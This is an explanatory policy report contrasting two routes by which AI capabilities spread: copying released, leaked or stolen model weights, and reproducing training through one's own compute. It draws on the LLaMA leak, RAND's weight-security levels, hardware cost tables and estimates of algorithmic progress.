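# Copying Released AI Models and Reproducing Their Training: Two Ways Capabilities Spread

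## What it takes to have a capable model, and what it takes to make one

The capabilities of an artificial intelligence (AI) model are the tasks it can perform, such as writing working software or translating a contract. Once one developer has built a model with a new capability, others can get that capability by copying the file that holds the trained model or by training their own model to do the same things. Copying takes hours once the file is available. Training an equivalent model requires computing hardware, data and skilled engineers, and has taken developers anywhere from months to years. Writers on AI policy often call both "diffusion" or "proliferation", although an organisation may well be able to do only one of them.

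### Weights, training and inference

Most current AI models are neural networks, which consist of layers of small processing units joined by connections. Each connection has a number for its strength, called a weight. Llama 3.1 405B, a language model from Meta, has about 405 billion weights. As *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) puts it, "model weights are just numbers", and a user also needs inference software, the program that carries out the calculations. Anyone who has the weights can usually rewrite that program without much trouble, though very small differences in the code can determine whether the model works as it should.

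A training run is the computation that produces a model's weights from data. The weights start as random numbers, and an algorithm adjusts them whenever the model makes mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes two main stages of training. In the first, pre-training, developers feed the model billions or trillions of examples, and a language model learns to predict what text comes next. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a "base model" with broad knowledge.

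Post-training then makes the base model useful. Developers train it further on examples of the behaviour they want and apply reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm rewards the model's good outputs and penalises its bad ones. These rewards and penalties can be based on human preferences or, in mathematics and programming, on whether the answer is correct. Post-training takes moderate computation and a great deal of human labour. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the same report.

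Researchers measure the size of a training run by its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations it uses, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, took at least 10²³ FLOP to train. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, name GPT-4 as the first model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, which is 100 times 10²³. They also warn that compute does not guarantee a powerful model, because training at that scale is a hard engineering problem that requires talented researchers.

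Inference is running the finished model on an input to compute an output. Whoever runs the model pays for inference every time, while the developer pays for the training run only once.

### Downloading a model and using it through a service

Outsiders commonly use a developer's model in one of two ways. One is to send requests to the developer's computers, through a chat window or through an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send the requests. The weights stay with the developer. A model that outsiders can use only in this way, or not at all, is a closed model.

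The other way to get a capable model is to download its weights and run them. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) requires an open-weight model to come with its complete weights, its tokenizer (which cuts text into the units the model processes), a full account of its architecture, and enough code to run it on any input. The paper does not require training data or training code, and developers of open-weight models often keep both private.

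*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what a developer can do while it hosts a model: monitor and limit usage, investigate abuse, update the safeguards, revoke a customer's access, or shut the model down. The developer can do none of this with a copy that someone has downloaded.

A downloaded model still isn't free to use. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the availability of a component from access to it, which requires hardware, skill and money. It estimates that running Llama 3.1 405B on one's own machines takes at least eight Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $200,000 at early-2025 prices. That estimate assumes the weights are rounded to a lower precision, and it excludes the cost of servers. Renting is often easier, but even buying the chips costs only around a thousandth of what it costs to develop a leading system. The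 two figures concern different models, so the comparison is meaningful only as an order of magnitude.

### Copying and reproduction

Copying a model means obtaining another developer's trained weights, through release, leak or theft. Reproducing it means reaching the same capability through one's own training run, whether or not that run follows the original method. Unlike copying, reproduction gives a developer the ability to make such models, which it can learn from the first developer's methods if they were published and must otherwise rebuild for itself.

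Having a capable model takes different resources from making one, as two hypothetical actors show. A software firm with thirty employees has downloaded the weights of a strong model and rents enough chips to run it, but nobody there has ever trained a large model and the firm could not afford to try. A national laboratory has no copy of that model, but it has a big computing cluster, a large store of text and a team that has trained several models, and it could train an equally capable one within a year.

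The firm has the capability today, and the laboratory will have it in a year. By then the laboratory will also have the people and machines that produced its model, and can start on a better one. The firm can adapt the model it downloaded by fine-tuning (further training of existing weights, usually with far less compute than the original run), but to get a much stronger one it has to wait until a developer releases new weights or fails to protect them. If every developer stopped releasing weights tomorrow, the firm would keep its model but fall steadily behind, while the laboratory's plans would hardly change. A severe chip shortage would hurt the laboratory more, because it might lose its training run, while the firm would need only enough hardware for inference.

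A customer with API access to the strong model can use the capability only as long as the developer allows it, and has neither a copy of the model nor the means to make one.

The firm cannot work out from the weights how the model was trained, as Hatta (2026) explains in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*. The outcome of a training run depends on the training code and the dataset, and also on settings such as the learning rate, the random numbers drawn during the run, the software versions and the exact hardware. If a developer releases only the weights, a third party cannot reconstruct the model, or even check that the weights came from the procedure the developer described. Even if the developer releases the code, the dataset and all the other details, a second run may not produce identical weights.

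Hatta wants a standard under which a rebuild matches the original bit for bit. Reproduction, as this report uses the term, requires only a model that can do the same things, so the laboratory doesn't need to match the original's 405 billion numbers. This is why a laboratory can reproduce a model even when the first developer discloses nothing. Someone who steals a developer's training code but not its weights has a head start on reproducing the model but hasn't copied it.

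Distillation, or training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model, also falls between copying a model and reproducing its training. The distiller runs its own training but relies on another developer's finished model.

### Obtaining, making, using

"Diffusion" can mean that someone becomes able to obtain a capability, that someone becomes able to make it, or that many people use it. Three well-known works each use the word mainly in a different one of these senses.

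Sources use "diffusion" in different senses. *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, Ben Cottier's 2022 study for Rethink Priorities of the spread of models like GPT-3, is the source of much of the field's vocabulary. It uses "diffusion" to mean that an actor acquires some product of AI research, such as a trained model, a dataset or a piece of code, which is obtaining. When Pilz and colleagues write that capabilities diffuse, they mostly mean that falling costs let more actors train a model to a given level, which is making. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that AI systems are diffusing faster than many earlier technologies in some places, meaning that people are taking them up, for which its glossary has the better word "adoption".

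The use of capable models, possession of their weights and the ability to train them can spread to very different extents. Almost a billion people use general-purpose AI, according to the report, and that number could double without any more organisations obtaining a frontier model's weights or learning to train one. The gap between obtaining a model and making one was already wide in 2022. Cottier thought that hundreds to thousands of people had the resources and talent to run a GPT-3-like model independently. He was 85% confident that the only publicly known developers of such models were companies that did machine-learning research and had more than $10 million in capital, or collaborations that included such a company.

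Cottier estimated that running BLOOM, an open model about the size of GPT-3, for 24 hours would produce 150 million words and cost about $240 in computing. One very good computer science graduate who had taken a relevant course could set it up in three months. To train an equivalent model, an actor with a compute budget of about $10 million would have needed around four people with two years of collective experience in training large language models. These are rough figures for an older generation of models, and the requirements for both running and training models have grown since. Large-scale use was also expensive. Cottier put the cost of the largest deployment that made economic sense at 20% of the cost of developing the model, with a 90% interval from 10% to 68%.

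Copying and reproduction concern how people obtain or make a model, not how widely people adopt it. Adoption depends on prices, habits, regulation and other factors. A capability can matter a great deal even when only a few people have it, for example if they use it for a cyberattack.

### Cottier's terms for how models spread

In the introduction to his series *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, Cottier asks how advanced AI "or the means of producing it" might spread, which is close to the distinction between an object and the ability to make it. But his categories are based on how an actor acquired something, and they don't exactly match the two channels.

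| Cottier's term | What happens | Channel |
|---|---|---|
| Open publication | The original developer makes something public, or permits it | Copying, if it is the weights; if it is code, data or methods, a help to reproduction |
| Replication | Another developer trains a model from random weights with an identical architecture and comes within 2% of the original on the same benchmarks (standard tests) | Reproduction |
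| Incremental research | Another developer makes a fairly small change to an existing method and gets a comparable or better result | Reproduction, if the result is a trained model |
| Multiple discovery | Two developers arrive at the same idea or result independently | Reproduction, if both train the model |
| Leaks and espionage | Someone takes something without permission | Copying, if it is the weights |

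Cottier left leaks and espionage out of his case studies because they did not seem to have played a part up to then. They still belong in the definition of copying, since someone who steals a model's weights has the same weights as someone who downloads them lawfully.

Replication is much narrower than reproduction. Cottier knew of two explicit attempts to replicate GPT-3, one by Meta, which succeeded with OPT-175B, and one by the research collective EleutherAI, which did not. But he also found nine GPT-3-like models that came out of incremental research before OPT-175B appeared in May 2022. Anyone counting only replications would have concluded that just one developer had caught up.

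The broad definition requires someone to decide what "the same capability" means, because a reproduction claim is hard to check if it doesn't name the capability. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026), which models who gains when a developer withholds its weights, sensibly requires a substitute to be adequate for a specified capability over a specified period. Under this rule, one model may replace another for finding software vulnerabilities but not for carrying out an intrusion unaided.

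Formal models of diffusion treat the two channels differently. Pilz and colleagues first assume that actors can obtain a model only by training it themselves. They later add services, released weights and industrial espionage as other routes to a capability. Commey includes all the routes from the start, among them independent development, theft, leaks, distillation and rivals' releases. Each route has its own rate, and the actor gains access at the earliest success. This is useful for estimating when an actor can first use a capability. But the access date doesn't distinguish an actor that stole a model from one that trained it, and only the second has shown that it can train a model of that strength.

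## Copying released weights

On 13 August 2026 the Chinese company DeepSeek published the finished weights of its language model V4 Pro on Hugging Face, a website from which anyone can download models. The model has 1.65 trillion weights according to Nvidia (2026), or 1.7 trillion according to DeepSeek's model card, as reported by SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry. Nvidia began offering the model through its own service on 24 August and posted a compressed version on 27 August. A preview had spread even faster in the spring. DeepSeek released it on 23 April, and Nvidia gives the same date for its hosted version.

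### Copies, compressed versions and hosts

The preview's model card, *DeepSeek V4 Pro*, links to downloads on Hugging Face and on ModelScope, a similar Chinese site. A second site that holds the same files is called a mirror, and anyone with a copy can set one up. If one site removes the model, users can get it from another.

Compressing a model means storing each weight with fewer bits. Developers often train with 16 or 32 bits per weight, and a compressed version may keep 8 or 4. Halving the number of bits halves the file size and the memory the weights occupy. It also makes the numbers less precise, which can make the model worse at some tasks. DeepSeek released the preview of V4 Pro in a mixture of 4-bit and 8-bit numbers, so even the original download was fairly small for the number of weights it contained.

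Many people use released models through a host, which loads the weights onto its own chips and sells access through an API, so its customers need no special hardware. The French company Mistral released Mistral Large 3, a model with 675 billion weights, in December 2025. The Decoder reported that customers could use it through Amazon, Microsoft's Azure, IBM and Together AI as well as through Mistral. Each host can watch for misuse and cut customers off, much as the developer of a closed model can. But under a permissive licence the original developer has no say in whom a host serves, and a customer turned away by one host can try another or download the weights. DeepSeek applies its terms of service to people who use its API, but anyone can download the weights under the MIT licence, which permits almost any use.

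### Hours to copy, months to train

Download time depends on the number of weights, the bits per weight and the connection speed. A model with one trillion weights stored at 8 bits (one byte) each fills 1 terabyte (TB), or 8 trillion bits. At 1 gigabit (one billion bits) per second, it takes 8,000 seconds to download, or about 2.2 hours. At a tenth of that speed, it takes about 22 hours.

To run the model, a user must fit the weights into the chips' memory. Nvidia's H200, a data-centre chip, has 141 gigabytes (GB). Solaiman and colleagues add about 20% to a model's size for everything else that must be in memory while it runs. The table applies these figures to three models. V4 Pro appears twice because it mixes 4-bit and 8-bit numbers, so its size is somewhere between the two rows.

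| Model | Size of the weights | Download at 1 gigabit per second | Memory with 20% added | H200 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One trillion weights at 8 bits | 1.00 TB | 2.2 hours | 1.20 TB | 9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, if all at 4 bits | 0.83 TB | 1.8 hours | 0.99 TB | 8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, if all at 8 bits | 1.65 TB | 3.7 hours | 1.98 TB | 15 |
| Mistral Large 3 at 8 bits | 0.68 TB | 1.5 hours | 0.81 TB | 6 |

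Eight H200s have 1,128 GB of memory in total, enough to hold the trillion weights in the first row with 128 GB left over. The table lists nine chips because the 20% allowance adds 200 GB. A user with only eight could keep the inputs short or compress the weights a little more. Newer chips have more memory, and Nvidia describes running a compressed version of the V4 Pro preview on four of its GB300 chips.

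V4 Pro uses only 49 billion of its weights to process each piece of text. This design, called a mixture of experts, saves a great deal of computation but no memory, because all the weights have to be loaded in case the next piece of text needs different ones.

Training takes far more hardware. Mistral trained Large 3 on 3,000 H200s, according to eWeek's *Mistral 3 Launches for Open AI Era*. That is 500 times as many chips as the six in the table. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the US research organisation RAND, cites an estimate that GPT-4 took thousands of GPU-years to train. A GPU-year is one chip running for a year, so eight of those chips would need 125 years to do even one thousand GPU-years of work. Training runs finish in months only because developers use so many chips at once, and a three-month run still lasts about a thousand times as long as the 2.2-hour download.

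### Why a release is permanent

Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) write in *Beyond the Binary* that open-weight models come with "no undo button". Every download is an exact copy that doesn't wear out and runs without any contact with the developer. Its holder can pass on more copies that are just as good, and deleting the original file doesn't affect any of them. The developer also has no full list of who has a copy, because its records don't include people who got the file from a friend or a mirror.

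A developer that regrets a release can take down its own files and ask other sites to do the same, which makes the model harder for casual searchers to find. It can also publish a safer version, though nobody has to switch to it. If its licence forbids certain uses, it can sue violators, but it first has to identify them. Özcan and colleagues mention allegations that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes even though the licence prohibited this.

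RAND concludes that securing particular copies of a model has no value once the model is public, and it leaves such models out of its security advice. The decision that matters comes before publication. A published model does fall behind newer ones. Most users will have moved on from a 2023 model by now, but anyone who finds it good enough for a task can use it indefinitely.

### The LLaMA leak

On 24 February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion weights. It offered them under a non-commercial licence to researchers whom it approved case by case. Meta did not yet intend to give up control of the models, but it found that it had little control once they were in circulation.

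On 3 March, a week after Meta began taking requests, someone posted a torrent of LLaMA on the forum 4chan, according to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*. A torrent lets people download pieces of a file from one another, so there is no central server to switch off. The weights of the largest LLaMA model take up about 130 GB at 16 bits each, and would take about 17 minutes to download at 1 gigabit per second if other users could supply them that fast.

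People were running the model almost immediately. gHacks' *Brace for impact* reproduces a 4 March post by a user who had loaded the smallest version, with 7 billion weights, using about 22 GB of memory on a graphics chip. A top gaming card of the time had 24 GB. At 4 bits per weight, that version takes less than 4 GB, which fits in an ordinary laptop's memory. The user needed neither Meta's computing cluster nor the 1.4 trillion tokens (words and pieces of words) of text on which Meta had trained the larger models.

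In a statement for Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, Meta did not deny the leak and defended its policy of sharing models with researchers. Meta also sent takedown requests, including one to the code-sharing site GitHub claiming that an upload of the weights infringed copyright. That upload went offline, but the torrent did not depend on GitHub.

Three months later, LLaMA was still available "to anyone, anywhere in the world, without monitoring or oversight", US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley (2023) wrote to Meta's chief executive. They thought Meta should have expected the model to spread, given how few protections it had built into the release, and they asked how many researchers it had approved and what it had done to track the copies. They also pointed out that Meta called the episode a leak while its chief AI scientist was describing open models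 as key to its commercial success. By then other developers had built on LLaMA, including a Stanford group that made a chatbot called Alpaca.

It is hard to say how much the leak changed, because Meta itself published the weights of later Llama models. But the restriction to approved researchers lasted seven days, which is fairly clear evidence of how quickly weights can spread.

### Release, leak and theft

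A release, a leak and a theft of model weights all give someone the same file, but they can differ greatly in how many other people get it and who knows about it.

A release makes the weights available to everyone at once, and the developer chooses the date, the licence and the safety tests done beforehand. A leak can spread just as widely, but without the developer's permission, which matters more to a company with a legal department than to a hobbyist or a criminal. Amazon and Microsoft could offer Mistral Large 3 to their customers at its launch, whereas a host that openly sold access to the leaked LLaMA weights would have risked a takedown notice like the one GitHub received. A leak therefore most benefits people who can run the model themselves and don't mind using it unlawfully.

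Theft may give the weights to only one new holder, who has good reasons to keep them private, since publishing them would give rivals the same model and reveal the theft to the victim. A thief can also target a closed frontier model, while people who rely on releases are limited to what developers choose to publish. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have been about four months behind the closed frontier on average, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress.

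Public records are a poor guide to how often weights are stolen, because a thief can keep a copy private. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had "irreversibly leaked". It was referring to LLaMA and to a Mistral model that leaked in January 2024. Both cases came to light because the files were on the internet.

RAND's 2024 report focused on weights because copying a model takes far fewer resources than reproducing it. Someone who has stolen the weights needs only the model's architecture, which they may be able to infer from the weights, and enough compute for inference, which RAND estimated costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens. The report defined five security levels by the attackers a developer could keep out. Level 1 is enough against amateurs, level 3 against organised criminals and insiders, and level 5 against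 a state that has made the developer a priority target.

There is little public evidence of which security levels developers have reached. In a talk titled *Security*, Thiergart (2025), co-lead of a task force on level 5, estimated that most frontier developers were finishing level 2 or settling into level 3, with some much lower. Thiergart was in regular contact with the companies, but the estimate was informal, and none of them had published its level. AI Lab Watch, a critic of the companies, complained that Google DeepMind's safety framework only recommended security levels, roughly 2 to 4, and gave no details that would make the plans credible.

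RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026), published in August, gives more detailed guidance. It lists 262 security controls that a developer could put in place within six to 12 months, though these would still fall short of the level needed against a determined state. Distillation is also a concern, because it requires only access to a model's answers, not theft of the file. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reported that three US agencies accused six Chinese AI firms in September 2026 of large-scale distillation of American models.

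### What the holder of a copy still lacks

Anyone can download both the base model and the finished version of Mistral Large 3 under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. But the European Open Source AI Index, which records what developers disclose, found no training code and no information about the pre-training or fine-tuning data, so someone who has the weights cannot repeat the training.

The holder also lacks most of the know-how. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) observe in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that, unlike weights, the methods behind a good model generally don't exist as one digital object. They are spread over source code, documents, messages, experimental systems and the memories of staff. This makes them harder to protect than weights, since someone can give away an important idea in a short conversation, but also hard to collect in full.

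Some of the know-how may be public in other forms. DeepSeek published a technical report on V4, and V4's model card describes the architecture and names the algorithm that adjusted the weights in training. Someone who steals the weights of a closed model may get no such documents, and so could know less about that model than an ordinary user of an open model knows about theirs.

Serving many people takes more hardware than running the model once. All users can share one set of weights in memory, but the system also has to store intermediate results for each conversation in a key-value cache. For Llama 3.1 405B, Solaiman and colleagues put this cache at 123 GB for a conversation of the maximum length. Ten such simultaneous conversations would need about 1.2 TB, more than the 810 GB the weights occupy at 16 bits. Most conversations are much shorter, and newer designs need less memory. SemiAnalysis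 describes a method in V4 Pro that compresses part of this cache fourfold. A service with thousands of simultaneous users still needs many servers and people who know how to run them. Nvidia's *mistralai / mistral-large-3-675b-instruct-2512* warns that Mistral Large 3 can be hard to deploy efficiently with limited resources or at scale.

People who copy a model's weights also don't get the next model. Those who downloaded the V4 Pro preview in April had to wait until August for DeepSeek to publish the finished weights.

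### Who can run a copy

These limits might suggest that copying weights spreads a capability only as fast as people can get hardware, rather than instantly. Anyone can download V4 Pro in an afternoon, but few people own eight H200s. Solaiman and colleagues give an early-2025 price of about $32,000 each, so eight would cost about $256,000, not including the server.

The objection is correct for individuals who want to run the largest models on their own machines, but much weaker for organisations. Spending a quarter of a million dollars is routine for a university, a ministry or a medium-sized company, though a lot for a small firm, and all of them can rent chips by the hour instead. People who use a host need no hardware, and they had to wait less than a day for the V4 Pro preview. They are subject to the host's rules, however, so the shortage of hardware mainly protects against people whom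 no host would accept and who can neither buy nor rent the chips.

Individuals have not had to wait very long either. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a single top gaming card, Nvidia's RTX 5090 (less than $2,500), matched the frontier of six to 12 months earlier. In Epoch's data, for example, EXAONE 4.0 32B, from the South Korean company LG, scored 74% on GPQA-Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, in July 2025. In December 2024, seven months earlier, OpenAI's o1 had scored 75% and was among the best models in the world.

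Epoch calculated what would fit on the card in much the same way as the table above. The RTX 5090 has 32 GB of memory, or 29.8 gibibytes (GiB, a slightly larger unit in which programs report memory). Epoch set aside 6.6 GiB for the key-value cache and 2 GiB for other needs, and assumed a little over 4 bits per weight, which gave a limit of about 40 billion weights. It then drew one trend line through the best models under that limit and another through the best models of any size, and measured the average time between them. The lag was 7.4 months on GPQA-Diamond, 7.3 months on MMLU-Pro (a broad test of knowledge and reasoning), and 6.3 months on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which includes those two tests. It was 12.4 months on LM Arena, where people compare answers without knowing which model wrote them.

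The LM Arena figure may be closer to the lag a user would notice. Epoch warns that developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular tests, so the lag in everyday use could be longer than test scores suggest. Epoch's memory budget also assumes fairly short texts of about 8,000 tokens. Models that reason at length can write 20,000 tokens in one answer, which Epoch estimates would need a 15 GiB cache. That would leave room for only about 25 billion weights, too few for the LG model, unless the user shrinks the cache.

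Epoch's finding answers the objection only in part, because the model that runs on the gaming card isn't o1. It is a much smaller model that LG trained and released, and that did about as well on the test. Training therefore took up most of those seven months, and copying came only at the end, when anyone with an RTX 5090 could download the new model within minutes. Frontier performance will keep reaching home computers at this pace only if developers keep training small models and publishing them. The big models are still too large for home computers. Even at 4 bits, the weights of V4 Pro would fill 26 of these cards.

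Consumer GPUs are still much cheaper than data-center GPUs, which makes home use attractive. *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* (2026) puts a card of this generation at about $2,000, against more than $25,000 for an H100, though it adds that running a dependable local service still takes expertise. Epoch's lag describes the models of mid-2025 and may have changed since. In *The Desktop Frontier*, a talk by an engineer who works on local AI, Osman (2026) forecast that a single RTX 5090 would match GLM 5.2, one of the largest open models of the day, in roughly 18 months. This is a practitioner's guess, and it is slower than Epoch's trend would suggest, since GLM 5.2 was an open model rather than a closed frontier model.

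## Reproducing a training run: compute, data and skill

A developer that wants a capability but cannot copy the weights has to train its own model. It can try to repeat the original run with the same architecture, data and settings, or match the capability some other way.

Repeating a training run exactly helps scientists check a published result, and Meta attempted something close to it with OPT-175B, its imitation of GPT-3. But exact repetition requires the training recipe, which developers of the strongest closed models now keep private. Pilz and colleagues point out that OpenAI published details of GPT-2's architecture, data and algorithms in 2019, but almost none for GPT-4 in 2023.

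Forecasters nearly always need to ask when someone will match a capability by any route. Suppose a government wants to know when a rival state will have a model that can find unknown flaws in widely used software. The government does not care how many layers that model has or what text its developers trained it on.

### Why a fixed capability gets cheaper

Pilz and colleagues describe training as two conversions. A developer invests *i* dollars, which buy *b* = f_h(*i*) operations, where f_h is the price-performance of the hardware. Those operations produce a model with performance *p* = f_a(*b*), where f_a is algorithmic efficiency, so *p* = f_a(f_h(*i*)). Performance here is directly measurable, such as the share of images a model classifies correctly. A model's capabilities can appear fairly suddenly as its performance rises.

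Both conversions improve over time, which has two effects. The access effect is that reaching a given level of performance costs less each year, so more developers can afford it. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that the same budget buys better performance each year, which also helps the biggest spenders.

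In one example, a large investor, a medium-sized company and an individual all start out unable to train a model with some "Capability X". As efficiency improves, the large investor reaches Capability X first, then the company, and finally the individual. By the time the individual reaches it, the large investor has a much better model.

Other developers can catch up with the leader when a task has a performance ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so the leader has almost nothing left to gain. Where there is no ceiling, leaders have tended to widen their lead by spending more. GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million to train in 2020, while GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023.

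Data on real models also show the compute needed for a fixed capability falling while the compute used at the frontier rises. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, analysed 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Among major developers, the compute needed for a modest score on the MMLU-Pro test fell 50-fold. Over the same period, the training compute of the best-scoring model rose nearly 5,000-fold, and Mertens and colleagues calculate that this increase alone could account for all of the improvement at the frontier.

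The access effect makes rules based on training compute go out of date. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that regulators would have to keep lowering the compute threshold above which they monitor training runs, and that the approach would probably fail if a single consumer graphics card could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

### How long a smaller developer has to wait

The model can be turned into a rough waiting time. Suppose that one developer has just spent a budget *B* on a training run, and a follower has only *B*/*k*. Each year, better algorithms cut the compute needed for the same result by a factor *e*, a dollar buys *h* times as much compute, and the follower's budget grows by a factor *g*. After *t* years the follower's budget is worth (*B*/*k*) × (*e·h·g*)^*t* at the prices and methods of the original run. The follower can match the original model when this equals *B*,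 so:

*t* = ln *k* / ln(*e·h·g*)

The formula is this report's own simplification. It assumes that rates are steady and that the follower has access to the same algorithms and chips as everyone else. Pilz and colleagues don't specify the shape of their functions or calculate a waiting time.

Pilz and colleagues cite a finding that the price-performance of AI chips doubled about every two years, which gives *h* = 1.41. At that rate, a follower with a fixed budget (*g* = 1) that is a tenth of the original (*k* = 10) waits ln 10 / ln 4.23, or about 1.6 years, if *e* is 3. If *e* is 16, it waits about nine months.

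Two old cases suggest that the formula is roughly right. In 2022, two years after GPT-3, the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price. The formula predicts that a fall of that size takes 1.6 years at *e* = 3. For ImageNet, one estimate is that the compute needed halved every nine months, which makes *e* about 2.5. At that rate, the formula predicts that a 200-fold fall in cost takes 4.2 years, and the actual fall took four years.

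Because of the logarithm, a follower with a hundredth of the budget waits only twice as long as one with a tenth. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a rate of about 1.3 a year for *h* and *From AGI to ASI* (2026) one of about 1.5, but the choice between them changes the 1.6 years by only about a month. Growth in the follower's budget matters more. If the budget grew 2.5-fold a year, roughly the rate at which investment in computing hardware has grown over the last decade according to *From AGI to ASI*, the wait at *e* = 3 would fall to just under a year.

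Catching up with the frontier depends only on the two budgets, because the leader gets the same better algorithms and cheaper chips, so *e* and *h* cancel out. If both budgets grow at the same rate, the follower's stays at a tenth of the leader's and it never catches up, although it keeps reaching the leader's old capabilities after the same delay. If the follower's budget doubles relative to the leader's each year, it catches up after 3.3 years. If the leader's budget grows 2.5-fold a year while the follower's stays flat, the follower matches the original model after 1.6 years, but by then the leader is spending about 43 times as much.

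### Why estimates of algorithmic progress differ

Most of the uncertainty in the waiting time comes from *e*. For years the usual figure was about 3, from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which used models from 2012 to 2023 and covered only pre-training. Two studies from December 2025 gave higher estimates, which differ considerably from each other.

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined scores from 38 benchmarks into one capability scale. To separate the effect of better algorithms from that of more compute, they needed to know how much a model's score on this scale rises when its developer increases only compute. They had enough data for this from only three groups of models: Meta's LLaMA, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, with four models each. They attributed the progress that compute could not explain to better algorithms and data.

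Ho and colleagues' central estimate is that the compute needed for a given capability falls about 6-fold a year. The estimate is 5-fold when they use the first LLaMA models, 4-fold with Llama 2 and 20-fold with Llama 3.1. Extra compute seems to have helped the Llama 3.1 models less, so they attribute more of the overall progress to algorithms. They could not explain why Llama 3.1 was different, and they give a range from 1-fold (no reduction) to 50-fold.

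The Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI, used a simpler method in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). For each of a series of score levels on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, it found the models that had reached that level with less training compute than any earlier model, and drew a line through them. On the median line, the compute needed to reach a given score falls 16-fold a year. A weighted average gives a fall of about 60-fold a year, though the author admits that the weights are subjective.

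The lines are based on very few models. At one score level the line falls 30,000-fold a year, and at the next only 2-fold. The steep line begins with xAI's Grok 3, which took a huge amount of compute to train. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same level with much less. That difference did not come from a tenfold improvement in the efficiency of AI training during that week.

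A critic of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* argued that the result was due to Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, whose developers had used extra compute to make up for inefficient methods. The author reran the analysis without those models. The average fell from 57× to 44× per year, and the median stayed at 16×. The critic withdrew the point but still thought the method overstated progress, because developers of newer models are more likely to have tuned them for the tests. The two made fairly similar forecasts of how much the compute needed for one particular score would fall in the year to September 2026. The author forecast a 20-fold fall, and the critic about 13-fold.

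The two studies also measured somewhat different things. MIRI measured catch-up, its term for how quickly the compute needed for a capability falls after someone first reaches it. Ho and colleagues estimated how much algorithms contribute to progress in general, and excluded models they knew were distilled from others. Catch-up is the better measure of how long a follower must wait, since real followers use whatever help they can get. But that help includes distillation, so a rate of 16 may be too high for a developer that has no access to a stronger model's answers. Distillation probably doesn't explain most of the difference between the two studies' estimates, because Ho and colleagues got similar results when they included the distilled models.

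Studies with similar results may also be measuring different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates of a factor of about 3 or 4 a year, but one is for training compute, one is a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and one comes from the falling price of running open models. Estimates also depend on the choice of test. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, on image recognition, explains that an easy target makes algorithms look unimportant, because early models could have reached it with a little more compute, while a hard target makes algorithms look responsible for nearly all the progress.

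The value of *e* may also differ between large and small developers. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, 2025) removed well-known improvements from small language models to see how much each had contributed. The earlier 3-fold rate implies a 22,000-fold total gain between 2012 and 2023. In small models, they could account for a gain of less than 100-fold, even after adding other researchers' estimates for improvements they had not tested.

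They think the answer is mostly the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. Its advantage over the older LSTM design was 8-fold at an easy target and 29-fold at a harder one that took more compute. When they extended this trend to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, about the size of a typical notable training run in 2023, and added the other improvements, they could explain a 3,360-fold gain. They suggest that at around 10¹⁶ FLOP, algorithms may have improved only 20-fold in a decade, less than hardware did. That would make *e* about 1.35, and a follower with a tenth of the budget would wait 3.6 years.

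This is a good reason not to apply a rate from the frontier to a hobbyist. It is a weaker reason not to apply one to a company with a tenth of a frontier budget, whose runs are many millions of times larger than 10¹⁶ FLOP. The experiments were also very small, and Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* objects that their results had to be extrapolated by about five orders of magnitude. The 2024 paper had looked for an effect of scale in its own data and found it negligible. As another explanation, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that researchers developed algorithms suited to large runs because they expected runs to get larger. In that case, researchers with small budgets might have found better methods for small runs if more of them had been looking.

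The Epoch AI essay compares the published estimates and gives a guess of about 10 for *e*, with an 80% chance that it lies between 2 and 50. The table shows how long a follower with a tenth of the original budget would have to wait if *h* is 1.41.

| *e* | Source | Wait if the budget stays flat | Wait if the budget grows 2.5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 1.6 years | 1.0 years |
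| 6 | Ho and colleagues, central estimate | 1.1 years | 0.75 years |
| 10 | Epoch AI, best guess | 0.87 years | 0.65 years |
| 16 | MIRI, median | 0.74 years | 0.57 years |
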